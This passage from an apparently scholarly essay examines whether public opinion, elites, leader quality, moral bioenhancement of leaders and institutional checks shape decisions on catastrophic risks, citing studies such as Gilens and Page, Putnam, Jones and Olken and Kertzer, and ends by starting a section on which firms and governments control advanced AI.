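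Canada tried something like this from 2019. Most households received more in rebates than they paid directly in carbon charges, but many did not realise it, and the government dropped the consumer charge in 2025. This counts against relying on self-interest, since voters may not notice when a policy benefits them. It does not show that they lacked altruism, because many were mistaken about their own finances.

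Altruism doesn't guarantee support either. Two people who care equally about their great-grandchildren can disagree about whether nuclear power would protect or endanger them.

### Does policy follow majority opinion?

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, tested whether the US government does what most people want. They used 1,779 national survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each question, they estimated support among Americans with median incomes and among affluent Americans, those at the ninetieth income percentile, with household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also counted the powerful interest groups for and against each change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

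Middle-income and affluent Americans often want the same things. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between their preferences was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. A government that listened only to the affluent would often seem to be listening to everyone, so Gilens and Page used a regression to estimate the effect of each group's views while holding the others constant.

| Whose views | Estimated effect on policy, considered alone | Estimated effect with the other groups held constant |
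|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The effect of middle-income opinion almost disappeared. With the other groups neutral, the chance that the government adopted a change was about 30 per cent whether few or many middle-income citizens wanted it. When affluent support rose from one in five to four in five, the chance of adoption rose from 18 to 45 per cent. Governments were also slow to change policy, and even proposals that 80 per cent of the public favoured succeeded only about 43 per cent of the time.

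The model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and critics doubt that it can separate the influence of two groups who agree so often. Bashir (2015) argues that the method would tend to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens even if it were substantial. Gilens replies in *Simulating representation* that the margins of error hardly changed when he recalculated them using 2,000 random resamplings of the data.

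Branham, Soroka and Wlezien find in *When do the Rich Win?* that the rich and middle-income people agree on more than 90 per cent of policies, and that the rich win 53 per cent of the disagreements. At those rates, the two groups would disagree on at most about 178 of 1,779 questions, of which the rich would win 94 and middle-income people 84.

Enns adds in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that two groups can support a policy at different levels and still want the same outcome. If 85 per cent of the affluent and 70 per cent of the middle class support a bill, passing it satisfies both majorities despite the gap. Enns finds that even where such gaps exist, policy ends up about where it would if officials represented the middle class and ignored the affluent.

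Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, argues that people are not adequately represented if they get what they want only when the affluent want it too, because they have no power of their own. Gilens also calculates that the affluent are twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favour adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answers that this figure comes from 5.1 per cent of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes in over two decades. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, contends that studying only the questions on which groups differ produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within part of the data disappears or reverses in the whole.

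Gilens and Page's findings imply that persuading the majority would achieve little unless the affluent and interest groups changed their views too. If their critics are right, the majority and the affluent both usually get their way, and it is hard to tell from the data whose approval mattered. Neither result proves that a government can impose something most people strongly oppose, such as a fuel tax that infuriates drivers, because the regression describes typical proposals. Treaties may depend less on majority support. Gilens and Page cite earlier work by Jacobs and Page indicating that the public may have little or no influence on US foreign policy after controlling for the views of business leaders and other elites.

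### The people who can say no

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described treaty-making as a *two-level game*, in which negotiators bargain both with each other and with the people at home who must approve the result. A country's *win-set*, in Putnam's terms, is the set of agreements that would win approval at home. A treaty is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose two governments, A and B, want to ban a weapon and are negotiating over how many inspections to allow each year. A's president would accept as few as three and B's leader would allow as many as five, so they could agree on any number from three to five. But A's constitution requires 67 of its 100 senators to approve, and the senators want more inspections than the president does.

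| Inspections a year | Senators in A who would vote for the treaty |
|---|---|
| 3 | 40 |
| 5 | 58 |
| 7 | 67 |

B's generals, who could remove their leader, will accept no more than three inspections. A's win-set starts at seven, so there is no treaty, even though both leaders want one. If B's leader could talk the generals into accepting five, A's president would still need to win over nine more senators. Better instruments for detecting violations or a new military base in their home states might persuade them. If A required only a simple majority, it could already ratify a treaty with five inspections.

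These numbers are invented, but the talks before the 1963 test ban stalled over much the same issue, with the Soviet Union offering two or three inspections a year and the United States asking for seven.

A strict legislature can also help a negotiator. If B's leader were free to accept eight inspections, A's president could truthfully say that the Senate would reject a treaty with fewer than seven, and B might agree to seven. But if both sides have strict legislatures, neither may be able to give way.

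The later treaty to ban all nuclear tests shows that majority support can count for little at this stage. President Clinton signed it in 1996, and polls found that about four in five Americans supported it. In October 1999 only 48 senators voted for it, 19 fewer than it needed. Every state has two senators, so the 34 votes needed to block a treaty could come from states with less than a tenth of the US population.

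*Selectorate theory*, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in 2003, generalises the point about B's generals. The *selectorate* is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy the winning coalition may include millions of voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers and party officials.

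The size of the coalition affects what a leader will spend money on. Suppose a leader has a billion dollars to keep supporters loyal, and can either divide it among them or buy disease surveillance worth 300 dollars to every citizen. A coalition of 1,000 people will prefer the money, because each of them would get a million dollars. A coalition of ten million will prefer the surveillance, because each would get only 100 dollars in cash. A leader who needs many supporters therefore has a selfish reason to protect the public, and the supporters have a selfish reason to demand it.

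In a dictatorship, moral change among ordinary citizens might affect policy only if it led them to rebel. In a review that discusses a book by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, Bozoki (2013) notes that dictators can control widespread discontent by keeping the loyalty of the few people they need, but that determined civilian oppositions sometimes topple them. The theory that dictators depend on a few loyal people also gives some reason for hope about nuclear war and pandemics, since payment would be little use to generals who expected to die.

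### Does opinion follow leaders?

Opinion and policy can also match because voters adopt their leaders' views. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found a good deal of evidence for this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated surveys of the same people. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush and Al Gore argued about whether workers should invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Voters who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred, rather than switch to the candidate they agreed with.

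Such surveys don't show why people changed their minds. They might have deferred to a politician they trusted, or the politician's arguments might have convinced them. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017) distinguished between these explanations with the help of eight Democratic state legislators in the American Midwest. Each legislator was working on several disputed issues, such as the minimum wage or school vouchers, and the researchers looked for those on which constituents were least likely to agree with the legislator.

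In the first experiment, the researchers asked voters in one legislator's district for their opinions, then randomly chose about half to receive a letter in which the legislator took a position they did not already share. A week later, an apparently unrelated telephone survey reached 395 of the voters. Those who had received a letter were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him on its subject than those who had not.

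The other seven legislators took part in the second experiment, in which one version of the letter took no position, one stated a position with hardly any justification, and one argued for the position at length. The letter with hardly any justification moved opinion by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 (disagreement) to 1 (agreement), and the long argument moved it no further. Voters who received a letter stating a position they had previously disagreed with did not think less of the legislator, and the data rule out a fall in approval of more than about 0.03 on a similar scale.

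These effects are small, and the researchers measured them only a week after the letters arrived. Nobody sent the same voters a letter attacking the legislator's position, as an opponent would in a real campaign. But most people know little about their state legislators, and according to WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014), Butler would expect presidents and members of Congress to have larger effects. If a president could shift opinion on a close question by six points, support would rise from 46 to 52 per cent without any change in voters' motives.

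Leaders can also use this influence to oppose restraint, and when parties disagree, their supporters may become divided too. American voters have divided along party lines on climate change since the 1990s, as have their politicians. Voters who defer this readily will do little to obstruct leaders who agree with each other, so they can't be relied on to correct those leaders if they act recklessly.

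The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues in *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that decisions about war depend less on the public than on legislators, military commanders and senior officials. These insiders can obstruct a president directly, and voters judge whether to worry partly from what they say in public. In her account, Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam partly because he feared that hawkish politicians would otherwise damage his domestic programme. A president who wants restraint may therefore have to make concessions to hawks even if voters would accept restraint. In 1963, for example, Kennedy secured the military chiefs' support for the test ban partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests.

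### What would voters give up?

Persson and Savulescu could accept all this and still say that voters' selfishness prevents leaders from doing anything expensive. Paulo and Bublitz test this explanation against a 2015 Pew Research Center survey of 40 countries. Some 54 per cent of respondents considered climate change a very serious problem, but 78 per cent wanted their country to sign an international agreement to limit emissions. In the United States the figures were 45 and 69 per cent. Many people evidently supported a treaty without considering climate change a very serious problem.

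Paulo and Bublitz conclude that the main failure lies somewhere between citizens' attitudes and international negotiations, perhaps in poor political representation or the power of particular industries. They admit that the survey did not ask whether people would accept a lower standard of living, and that respondents might not act on their answers. Governments did adopt the Paris Agreement in December 2015, but it lets each country choose its own target. Public support for a treaty is therefore weak evidence of what voters would sacrifice.

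Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* describes a later survey by Andre and colleagues (2024). Gallup interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022, and asked whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 per cent said yes and another 6 per cent said they would give less. In the richest fifth of countries 62 per cent would give the full amount, compared with 78 per cent in the poorest fifth. Across all countries, 89 per cent of respondents said their government should do more to fight global warming.

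Bostrom guessed that half the world's people might take up a ruinous activity to save less than 1 per cent of their income. If people answered the Gallup survey sincerely, most would refuse.

The same survey found that people underestimated each other. On average they thought that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would give 1 per cent, which is 26 points too low. Each additional percentage point in someone's estimate went with a 0.46-point increase in their own probability of being willing to give. If higher expectations caused the greater willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But the survey cannot establish that, because generous people may assume that others resemble them.

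So part of what looks like selfishness may be pessimism about other people, like that of the two governments that armed because neither trusted the other to hold back. Publishing accurate figures to correct that pessimism would be much easier than improving people's character.

However, people who said they would give 1 per cent did not have to pay it. Their answers are still some evidence of what they would do. In a separate American sample, people who said they would give 1 per cent donated 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who said they would not. Drilled, which covers climate change, reports that researchers in this field routinely check survey answers against actual donations. But a single donation costs far less than a permanent 1 per cent levy, and a donation that is 43 per cent larger may still be small.

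Referendums are a harder test of public support than surveys, and voters have often rejected climate measures in them. In 2018, 57 per cent of voters in Washington State rejected a fee on carbon emissions after opponents, mostly oil companies, spent over 30 million dollars campaigning against it. In 2021, 52 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and air travel. These results are stronger evidence for Persson and Savulescu's view than the surveys are for their critics' view.

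But in 2023, 59 per cent of Swiss voters approved a different climate law, which committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050 and relied on subsidies instead of new charges. The Swiss had probably not become much more altruistic in two years. Taxpayers still pay for the subsidies, though less visibly. Voters' reluctance to make sacrifices therefore rules out some policies but not others. It matters most when a problem can be solved only through obvious, personal and permanent sacrifices.

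### Is a committed minority enough?

If most people neither demand a policy nor strongly object to it, a smaller group might get it adopted. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a committed minority must be to overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name.

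The researchers then added confederates who always used a new name. In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21 per cent of the total, the convention survived, and on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with between 25 and 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent of the others adopted it. In one pair of trials, one extra confederate was enough to overturn the convention.

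A simple version of the researchers' model may explain why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each person uses whichever name most of their last twelve partners used. If 21 per cent of the group always use the new name and nobody else does yet, they will make up most of a person's last twelve partners about 0.5 per cent of the time. If they are 25 per cent of the group, this happens about 1.4 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, so a small difference in the number of confederates can decide whether the change spreads or dies out.

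Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. In their model, the threshold depends on how many past encounters people remember, and rises somewhat if they are attached to the old convention. Unlike in most politics, nobody in the experiment had a stake in which name won. Everyone wanted to match, whereas an oil company does not want to match the climate movement. The result applies better to professional norms, such as whether biologists routinely ask each other about laboratory accidents, since most people in a profession want to fit in. It also applies to harmful norms, and Centola and colleagues mention that governments could plant people in online communities to shift opinion.

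Activists often cite a much lower figure, 3.5 per cent. It comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research, which built on a dataset she compiled with Maria Stephan of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All of these campaigns sought to overthrow a government or win territorial independence, according to the Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists. None failed once 3.5 per cent of the population had taken part in a single peak event, such as a mass demonstration.

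Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes the 3.5 per cent figure as a historical tendency, not a law. An uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011 failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent, and organisation and leadership probably matter as much as numbers. Harvard Kennedy School reports Chenoweth's view that when 3.5 per cent of a population is active, a high proportion of the rest is likely to support them.

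The 3.5 per cent figure also probably doesn't apply to treaties or taxes. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and (mis)use of research*, criticises the climate group Extinction Rebellion for applying it to liberal democracies, when the data mainly concern the overthrow of autocratic governments. An autocrat may fall when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, but a democratic government deciding on a carbon tax doesn't depend on soldiers in that way, and opponents of the tax can organise too. In the United States, 3.5 per cent would be about 12 million people. The million who demonstrated for a nuclear freeze in New York in 1982 were about 0.4 per cent of the population, and they may still have influenced Reagan's policy.

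A minority of the same relative size can stop a policy. In November 2018 about 280,000 people in France, also around 0.4 per cent of the population, blocked roads and roundabouts on the first day of protests against a planned rise in fuel tax. The government abandoned the rise within three weeks. Polls suggested that most of the public sympathised with the protesters, so President Macron's parliamentary majority was not enough to save the tax rise.

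Blocking a change is generally easier than making one, and organised groups put much of their effort into blocking. Gilens and Page found that when interest groups took sides on a proposed change, most opposed it in 55 per cent of cases and favoured it in 36 per cent. An average membership group, such as a trade union, had about as much influence as an average business group, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in each dispute. Campaigners for a safety law might therefore gain more by recruiting a few more organisations than by trying to convert millions of people who will never contact a legislator about it.

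## Are the few who decide fit to decide?

A president can start a nuclear war no matter how kind the voters are, so anyone who wants morally better decisions could start by improving the people who make them. Improving the leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states would be a far smaller task than improving hundreds of millions of citizens. The American psychologist Kenneth Clark proposed something like this in 1971, decades before Persson and Savulescu wrote about the subject.

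### Drugs for people in power

Kenneth Clark was known for research on how racial segregation affected children, which the US Supreme Court cited in its 1954 ruling against segregated schools. In September 1971, in the central passage of his address as departing president of the American Psychological Association, he proposed that all leaders who controlled power, and everyone who aspired to join them, be required to "accept and use the earliest perfected form of psychotechnological, biochemical intervention". He said the treatment would make them use power well and would reduce or block their ability to use it destructively. An interviewer later read him the passage, which appears in Columbia University Libraries' *Kenneth Clark* (2006).

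The press called this a "peace pill", a name Clark rejected in an interview in Willem Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974). He said he had called for serious research into controlling destructive impulses and strengthening empathy. He had done no such experiments himself, and relied on the physiologist José Delgado's work on the parts of the brain that control emotions. But his address did propose compulsory treatment for leaders, which was the most controversial part of what the press reported.

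Clark wanted to start with leaders because he thought the immediate danger to humanity came from a few people with more power than anyone had ever held, not from criminals or poor people. He also thought that political competition rewarded the wrong qualities, such as aggressiveness and a kind of insensitivity that passes for realism.

He recalled that about 90 per cent of the press clippings he received were negative, and he told Columbia University Libraries' interviewer that the proposal was probably the most misunderstood idea he had ever communicated. Some critics did understand it. Time's *A Pill for Peace?* asked how anybody could separate the drive that makes a leader from the drive that leads to violence. If the drugs were voluntary, the people who most needed them would refuse, and if they were compulsory, whoever dispensed them would become the real ruler. The psychologist Karl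 Pribram objected that rational people, not enraged or insane ones, fight most wars. That is a good objection to a drug that only reduces anger, but a weaker one to a drug that increases empathy, because a calm and rational president who cared about foreigners would give their deaths more weight than one who did not.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1971) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a letter to Clark. He reasoned that the ideal biological weapon would be a virus that turned the enemy into pacifists, and that people would therefore resist it to the death. He blamed appeals to altruism for most of the mischief in the world and suggested, as a paradox, a drug that would make people completely selfish but sensible enough to see that meeting others' needs would benefit them in the long run. Leaders who took it would resemble Kant's intelligent devils. The idea has some merit, because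 a leader who will die for a cause is harder to deter than one who wants to live.

Almost fifty years later, Gregory Mark Conan, a psychology student, revived the idea in the Journal of Medical Ethics. In *Frequently overlooked realistic moral bioenhancement interventions* (2020), he argues that usable methods already exist, namely lithium, omega-3 supplements, and a weak electric current through the front of the head. He proposes requiring moral bioenhancement for police officers and political leaders. In passages quoted in Michael Cook's *Who needs 'moral bioenhancement' most?*, Conan says that society already holds these people to a higher moral standard, which they often fail to meet. He also suggests that power weakens good traits, so treatment might protect leaders from the effects of holding office.

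Conan reviews evidence that each method can reduce antisocial behaviour or racial bias, or increase self-control or traits such as fairness. Even if all of this evidence is sound, a modest average improvement in a laboratory or prison does not show that a head of government would decide better in a crisis.

In *Parliament Psychedelic*, McConnell makes the more cautious claim that if psychedelic drugs turn out to be effective moral enhancers, politicians would have a moral duty to take them, because they make decisions of great moral importance. Nobody would have to enforce this duty, but the politicians most likely to ignore it are presumably the ones Clark worried about.

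### Who would make leaders take them?

Clark eventually called his proposal impractical. He told an interviewer for Columbia University Libraries that decision makers would have to impose the treatment on themselves, and that they did not share his view that they were playing "Russian and American roulette".

Politicians sometimes bind themselves, especially when the rule takes effect later. The US Constitution, for example, delays any change in Congress's pay until after the next election. The US armed forces also check the mental health, drug use and reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, and remove those who fail. The president, who can order the use of those weapons, faces no such check. A legislature could extend the screening to future presidents without waiting for a drug.

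Somebody would still have to judge who passed, and a government could use the test to exclude its opponents. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed healthy dissidents as mentally ill. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, Robert Sparrow worries that people scientifically certified as morally better would seem to have a claim to extra political power. He adds that even if moral bioenhancement proves impossible, a bogus science of it could help authoritarians rule.

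A state might also refuse to have gentler leaders than its rivals. Clark agreed with critics that a change in only one major power would be devastating, and hoped that the United Nations would run the research so that no country dominated it. The danger depends on why the rival arms. In the earlier example of two fearful governments, each preferred to hold back if it was more than two-thirds sure that the other would. If government A's leader became visibly gentler, government B would be surer that A would hold back and more willing to do the same, making both countries safer. In the prisoner's dilemma, B arms whatever A does, so a gentler leader would only leave A's citizens exposed.

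Governments seldom know which of these situations they are in. Nuclear deterrence makes gentleness riskier, because a threat to retaliate works only if the enemy thinks the leader might kill millions of people in revenge. Each state would therefore want its rivals' leaders treated and its own left alone. Cheating would also be easy, because foreign inspectors could not be sure that a president was taking the pills, whereas they can use satellites to count missile silos.

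### How much does one leader matter?

Improving leaders would achieve little if circumstances dictated what they did. To test whether leaders affect economic growth, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000 (*Do Leaders Matter?*, 2005). They chose these cases because a bad economy often causes a change of leader, which makes it misleading to simply compare a country before and after the change. The economy had not determined when these 57 leaders died, so any unusual change in growth afterwards was probably due to the change of leader.

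They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it. Let σ be the ordinary variation in a country's growth from year to year, and let θ be the effect on annual growth of a leader one standard deviation better than average. If one leader's quality does not predict the next one's, the difference between the two five-year averages has a variance of

2σ²/5 + 2θ².

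The first term is noise, and the second comes from replacing the leader. Jones and Olken found that the total was about 31 per cent larger than the noise alone, so θ² is 0.31σ²/5. Since σ was about 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over a decade, that would make an economy 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

The effect came from autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 points, and it was stronger where the ruler had no legislature or political parties to contend with. In democracies, a leader's death had no detectable effect on growth. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year in the part of Mao's rule that the data cover and by 5.9 per cent a year after he died. But across all 57 cases, growth was about as likely to fall as to rise after the leader died.

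Findings about economic growth are only distantly relevant to catastrophe. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, though they warn that wars are so rare that their sample may have missed an effect. Their second study, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007), bears more directly on violence. It covers 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders since 1875, of which 59 succeeded. They concentrated on the 251 cases in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, because luck then largely decided whether the leader survived. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded. Bad weather had kept him from flying, so he had cut his visit short to catch a train.

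A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow the country's rules. Assassinating democratic leaders made no such difference. Small conflicts already under way tended to intensify after a successful assassination, while there was weaker evidence that large wars ended sooner.

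Comparing successful assassination attempts with failed ones cannot show how much of the difference came from a leader's death and how much from a crackdown by a leader who survived. Jones and Olken estimate, more speculatively, that most of it came from the deaths. Neither study measured anyone's morals, and an autocrat's successor might have allowed elections because he was weaker rather than kinder.

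It is also hard to tell which leaders are good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. If economists struggle to identify good leaders with decades of data, a panel that had to certify them in advance would probably do worse.

A democratic leader's character can still matter, because a leader can be constrained in one area and not in another. An American president needs Congress to raise a tax, but can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. For that decision the president is closer to an autocrat with no legislature, so the lack of an effect on economic growth in democracies is not much reassurance about war.

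### Are elites different from everyone else?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2022) reviewed experiments run on both ordinary people and elites such as politicians, officials and military officers. Each experiment changed some detail of a situation and measured how much people's answers changed. The two groups' reactions differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, after Kertzer corrected for the false positives that so many tests would produce.

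In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) left out placebos and non-political questions and combined similar treatments. They also looked separately at cases where a treatment had clearly affected one of the groups.

| Comparisons included | Number | Elites and public reacted differently |
|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 19 (12%) |
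| After exclusions and combining | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Only those that moved the public | 28 | 12 (43%) |
| Only those that moved the elites | 30 | 19 (63%) |

Most of the treatments had hardly any effect on anyone, and two groups will look alike when neither responds. The last two rows probably exaggerate the differences, though, because they include only cases in which one group appeared to react clearly. Some of those apparent reactions are due to chance, and the other group is unlikely to show the same reaction by chance.

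Kertzer also compared the foreign policy views of 5,741 American leaders and 20,479 members of the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The two groups' answers were much more alike after he adjusted for demographic differences. The unadjusted correlation in 2016 was only 0.38, while the adjusted correlation was at least 0.76 in every survey. This suggests that holding power does not make people think differently about politics. But a country's policy depends on its actual officials, whose education and backgrounds differ from the public's, so the unadjusted gap still matters.

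Experiments with money have found some more specific differences. *Economic Inequality*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes a study by Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2015) that compared 208 Yale law students with other Americans. Participants divided money between themselves and someone else at varying exchange rates. A student with 100 dollars who cares about equality gives up 20 when each dollar she gives up becomes four for the other person, so both end up with 80. When each dollar becomes only 25 cents, she gives up 80, and both end up with 20. A student who cares about efficiency, meaning the total the two receive, gives up more when each dollar becomes four and less when it becomes 25 cents.

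According to Boston University, the Yale students favoured efficiency over equality by four to one and Berkeley undergraduates by about three to two, while a broad sample of American adults split about evenly. The Yale students also gave more weight to their own payoffs than the broad sample did. The students were in their twenties and few of them will ever govern, although many American presidents and judges have come from such schools. A critic at Reason argues that how Yale students play an economic game against each other hardly shows what they would support in politics.

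A preference for efficiency may even help prevent catastrophes. Persson and Savulescu complain that people's sympathy does not grow with the number of victims, and someone who looks at totals is less likely to make that mistake. The Yale students' greater self-interest is more worrying.

Experienced negotiators are not simply selfish either. *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) studied 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if it is rejected. A purely self-interested player would accept any positive offer. The leaders rejected low offers more often than students and the general public did. According to UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest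 Bargain of All*, they also made fairer offers, apparently because they expected low ones to be rejected.

A treaty that would benefit every country could therefore fail because one government thought its share was insulting. But the sums in the experiment were trivial compared with the stakes of a nuclear crisis. Traits that are not especially moral, such as patience, may also matter. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues found in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* that more patient people were more likely to prefer trade treaties with many member countries.

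Elections could also select for selfishness. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2016) ran a laboratory game modelled on climate negotiations. Players contributed to a common fund and would probably lose their remaining money if the fund fell short of a target. In one version, groups elected representatives to play for them and could vote them out after each game. The groups tended to elect selfish players, who contributed too little and left fairer players to make up nearly all the shortfall. Everyone gained from reaching the target, but the selfish representatives and their groups gained most.

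Suppose six representatives need to contribute a total of 120. If one gives 10 instead of 20, the other five can still reach the target by giving 22 each. If all six groups elect someone who gives 10, the fund reaches only 60 and everyone probably loses. Each group has a reason to choose a hard bargainer, but this works only while enough other groups do not. Real voters choose leaders for many other reasons, and they know much less about how the candidates negotiate. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that voters would welcome Clark's treatment for their own side.

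*Use My Words against Me* found, in experiments on American state and local politicians, that many were no more committed to democratic principles than ordinary citizens. This weakens another old hope, that politicians protect democracy better than the public does. Elites therefore seem too much like other people, and too varied among themselves, to be trusted with power simply because they are elites.

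### Should a responsible few rule?

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas considered giving them that power anyway. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he argued that technology had extended the effects of human action so far that people now have duties to distant generations. Elected governments answer to people who can vote and lobby, which future generations cannot do. Jonas thought that perhaps only an elite was morally and intellectually capable of taking on this responsibility. He also saw that the communist governments of his time could impose sacrifices that a democracy might never accept.

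He did not regard this as a solution. He asked how such an elite would form and gain power, and he criticised Marxism for its utopian faith in technological progress. The Soviet record supports his doubts. Soviet planners did not need voters' consent to protect the future, but they used that freedom to divert the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow more cotton. Most of the sea has since dried up.

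In a passage that Andersson quotes, Persson and Savulescu also doubt that liberal democracy can make up for people's moral deficiencies. Yet they would rather improve democracies than replace them. Authoritarian rulers have the same evolved psychology as everyone else, so there is no particular reason to expect them to care more about strangers or the distant future. If they rule badly, their subjects have no peaceful way to remove them.

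An advocate of rule by a responsible few could reply that Persson and Savulescu compare a bad autocrat with an improved democracy that does not exist. If a catastrophe is approaching and voters remain as selfish as they are now, a good autocrat might be the better choice. But Jones and Olken's results suggest that a leader's quality matters more in an autocracy, for better or worse, so it would be reckless to accept autocracy without a reliable way to choose a good autocrat.

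A less drastic option for democracies is to give experts a narrow power and keep the right to take it back. Many let central banks set interest rates because elected politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election. A similar body could decide which DNA sequences suppliers must refuse to make. Its members would need good judgement about biology and could not easily extend their authority to anything else.

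### What if the few protect themselves?

Agreement among a few powerful people can benefit them while harming everyone else. Around 1960 the US government secretly built a bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia, but it never built shelters for most of the population. Leaders who expect to survive a war have less to fear from starting one, though there are good reasons to keep a government working after an attack.

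Suppose a confrontation adds 2 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, and a selfish leader would accept a 1 per cent risk of her own death for the political benefits. If she would die in the war, she avoids the confrontation. If a bunker gives her a three-in-four chance of surviving, her own added risk falls to 0.5 per cent and she goes ahead, although the danger to everyone else has not changed. A group of leaders could reason the same way about a danger that falls mainly on the poor or on later generations. Some people fear a more direct abuse, in which officials or companies use advanced AI to seize power.

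Elections, the most familiar safeguard, give leaders a selfish reason to keep voters alive and content. But voters cannot punish leaders for a catastrophe that nobody survives. They would have to judge them by near misses, which governments tend to hide. The public did not learn about the nuclear torpedo on the Soviet submarine B-59 until decades after the Cuban missile crisis.

Dividing power can stop a reckless decision before it causes a disaster. If one leader in twenty is reckless enough to order an unjustified nuclear strike, requiring the agreement of a second person, chosen independently, reduces the chance that both are reckless from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. If a reckless president can pick the second person and finds an equally reckless one half the time, the chance falls only to 2.5 per cent, so nearly half of the reduction depends on independence. Senator Ed Markey and Representative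 Ted Lieu have proposed barring a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war. A first strike would usually leave time for a second opinion, though retaliation against an incoming attack might not.

Informal restraint is a poor substitute for formal checks. During Richard Nixon's last days as president in 1974, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. This may have made the country safer, but Schlesinger had no clear legal authority to give this instruction, and a less responsible secretary could use the same method to take control.

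Disclosure helps when the few who decide would prefer to hide a danger. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing to the public until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. A few days later it went ahead with the May Day parade in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres from the reactor. A duty to report accidents to an outside body would make such concealment harder. Dangerous details can still be kept secret, because inspectors can examine a laboratory's safety record without publishing its methods for altering a virus.

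Exposing a secret programme may depend on insiders. This is a best-shot problem, so one conscientious person can be enough even if everyone else stays silent. If ten people know about a serious violation, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 65 per cent.

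Organisations often get rid of such people. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Protection for people like Hering would have to cover awkward questions as well as reports of crimes, and come from outside the chain of command. It should not cover every leak, since an insider who wrongly thinks the public needs to know how a weapon works could cause the catastrophe himself. A confidential route to independent inspectors or legislators would reduce that risk, provided they were not helping to keep the secret themselves.

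## Who has to act to govern advanced AI?

Very few organisations can build the best AI, just as very few can build nuclear weapons. But within months a great many people can use AI that is nearly as good. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American developers with a clear lead. Behind them are other American companies, such as Meta and Microsoft, and Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

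The companies developing advanced AI depend on a few hardware suppliers. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

| Stage | Main companies | Governments with most authority over them |
|---|---|---|
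| The strongest models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States |
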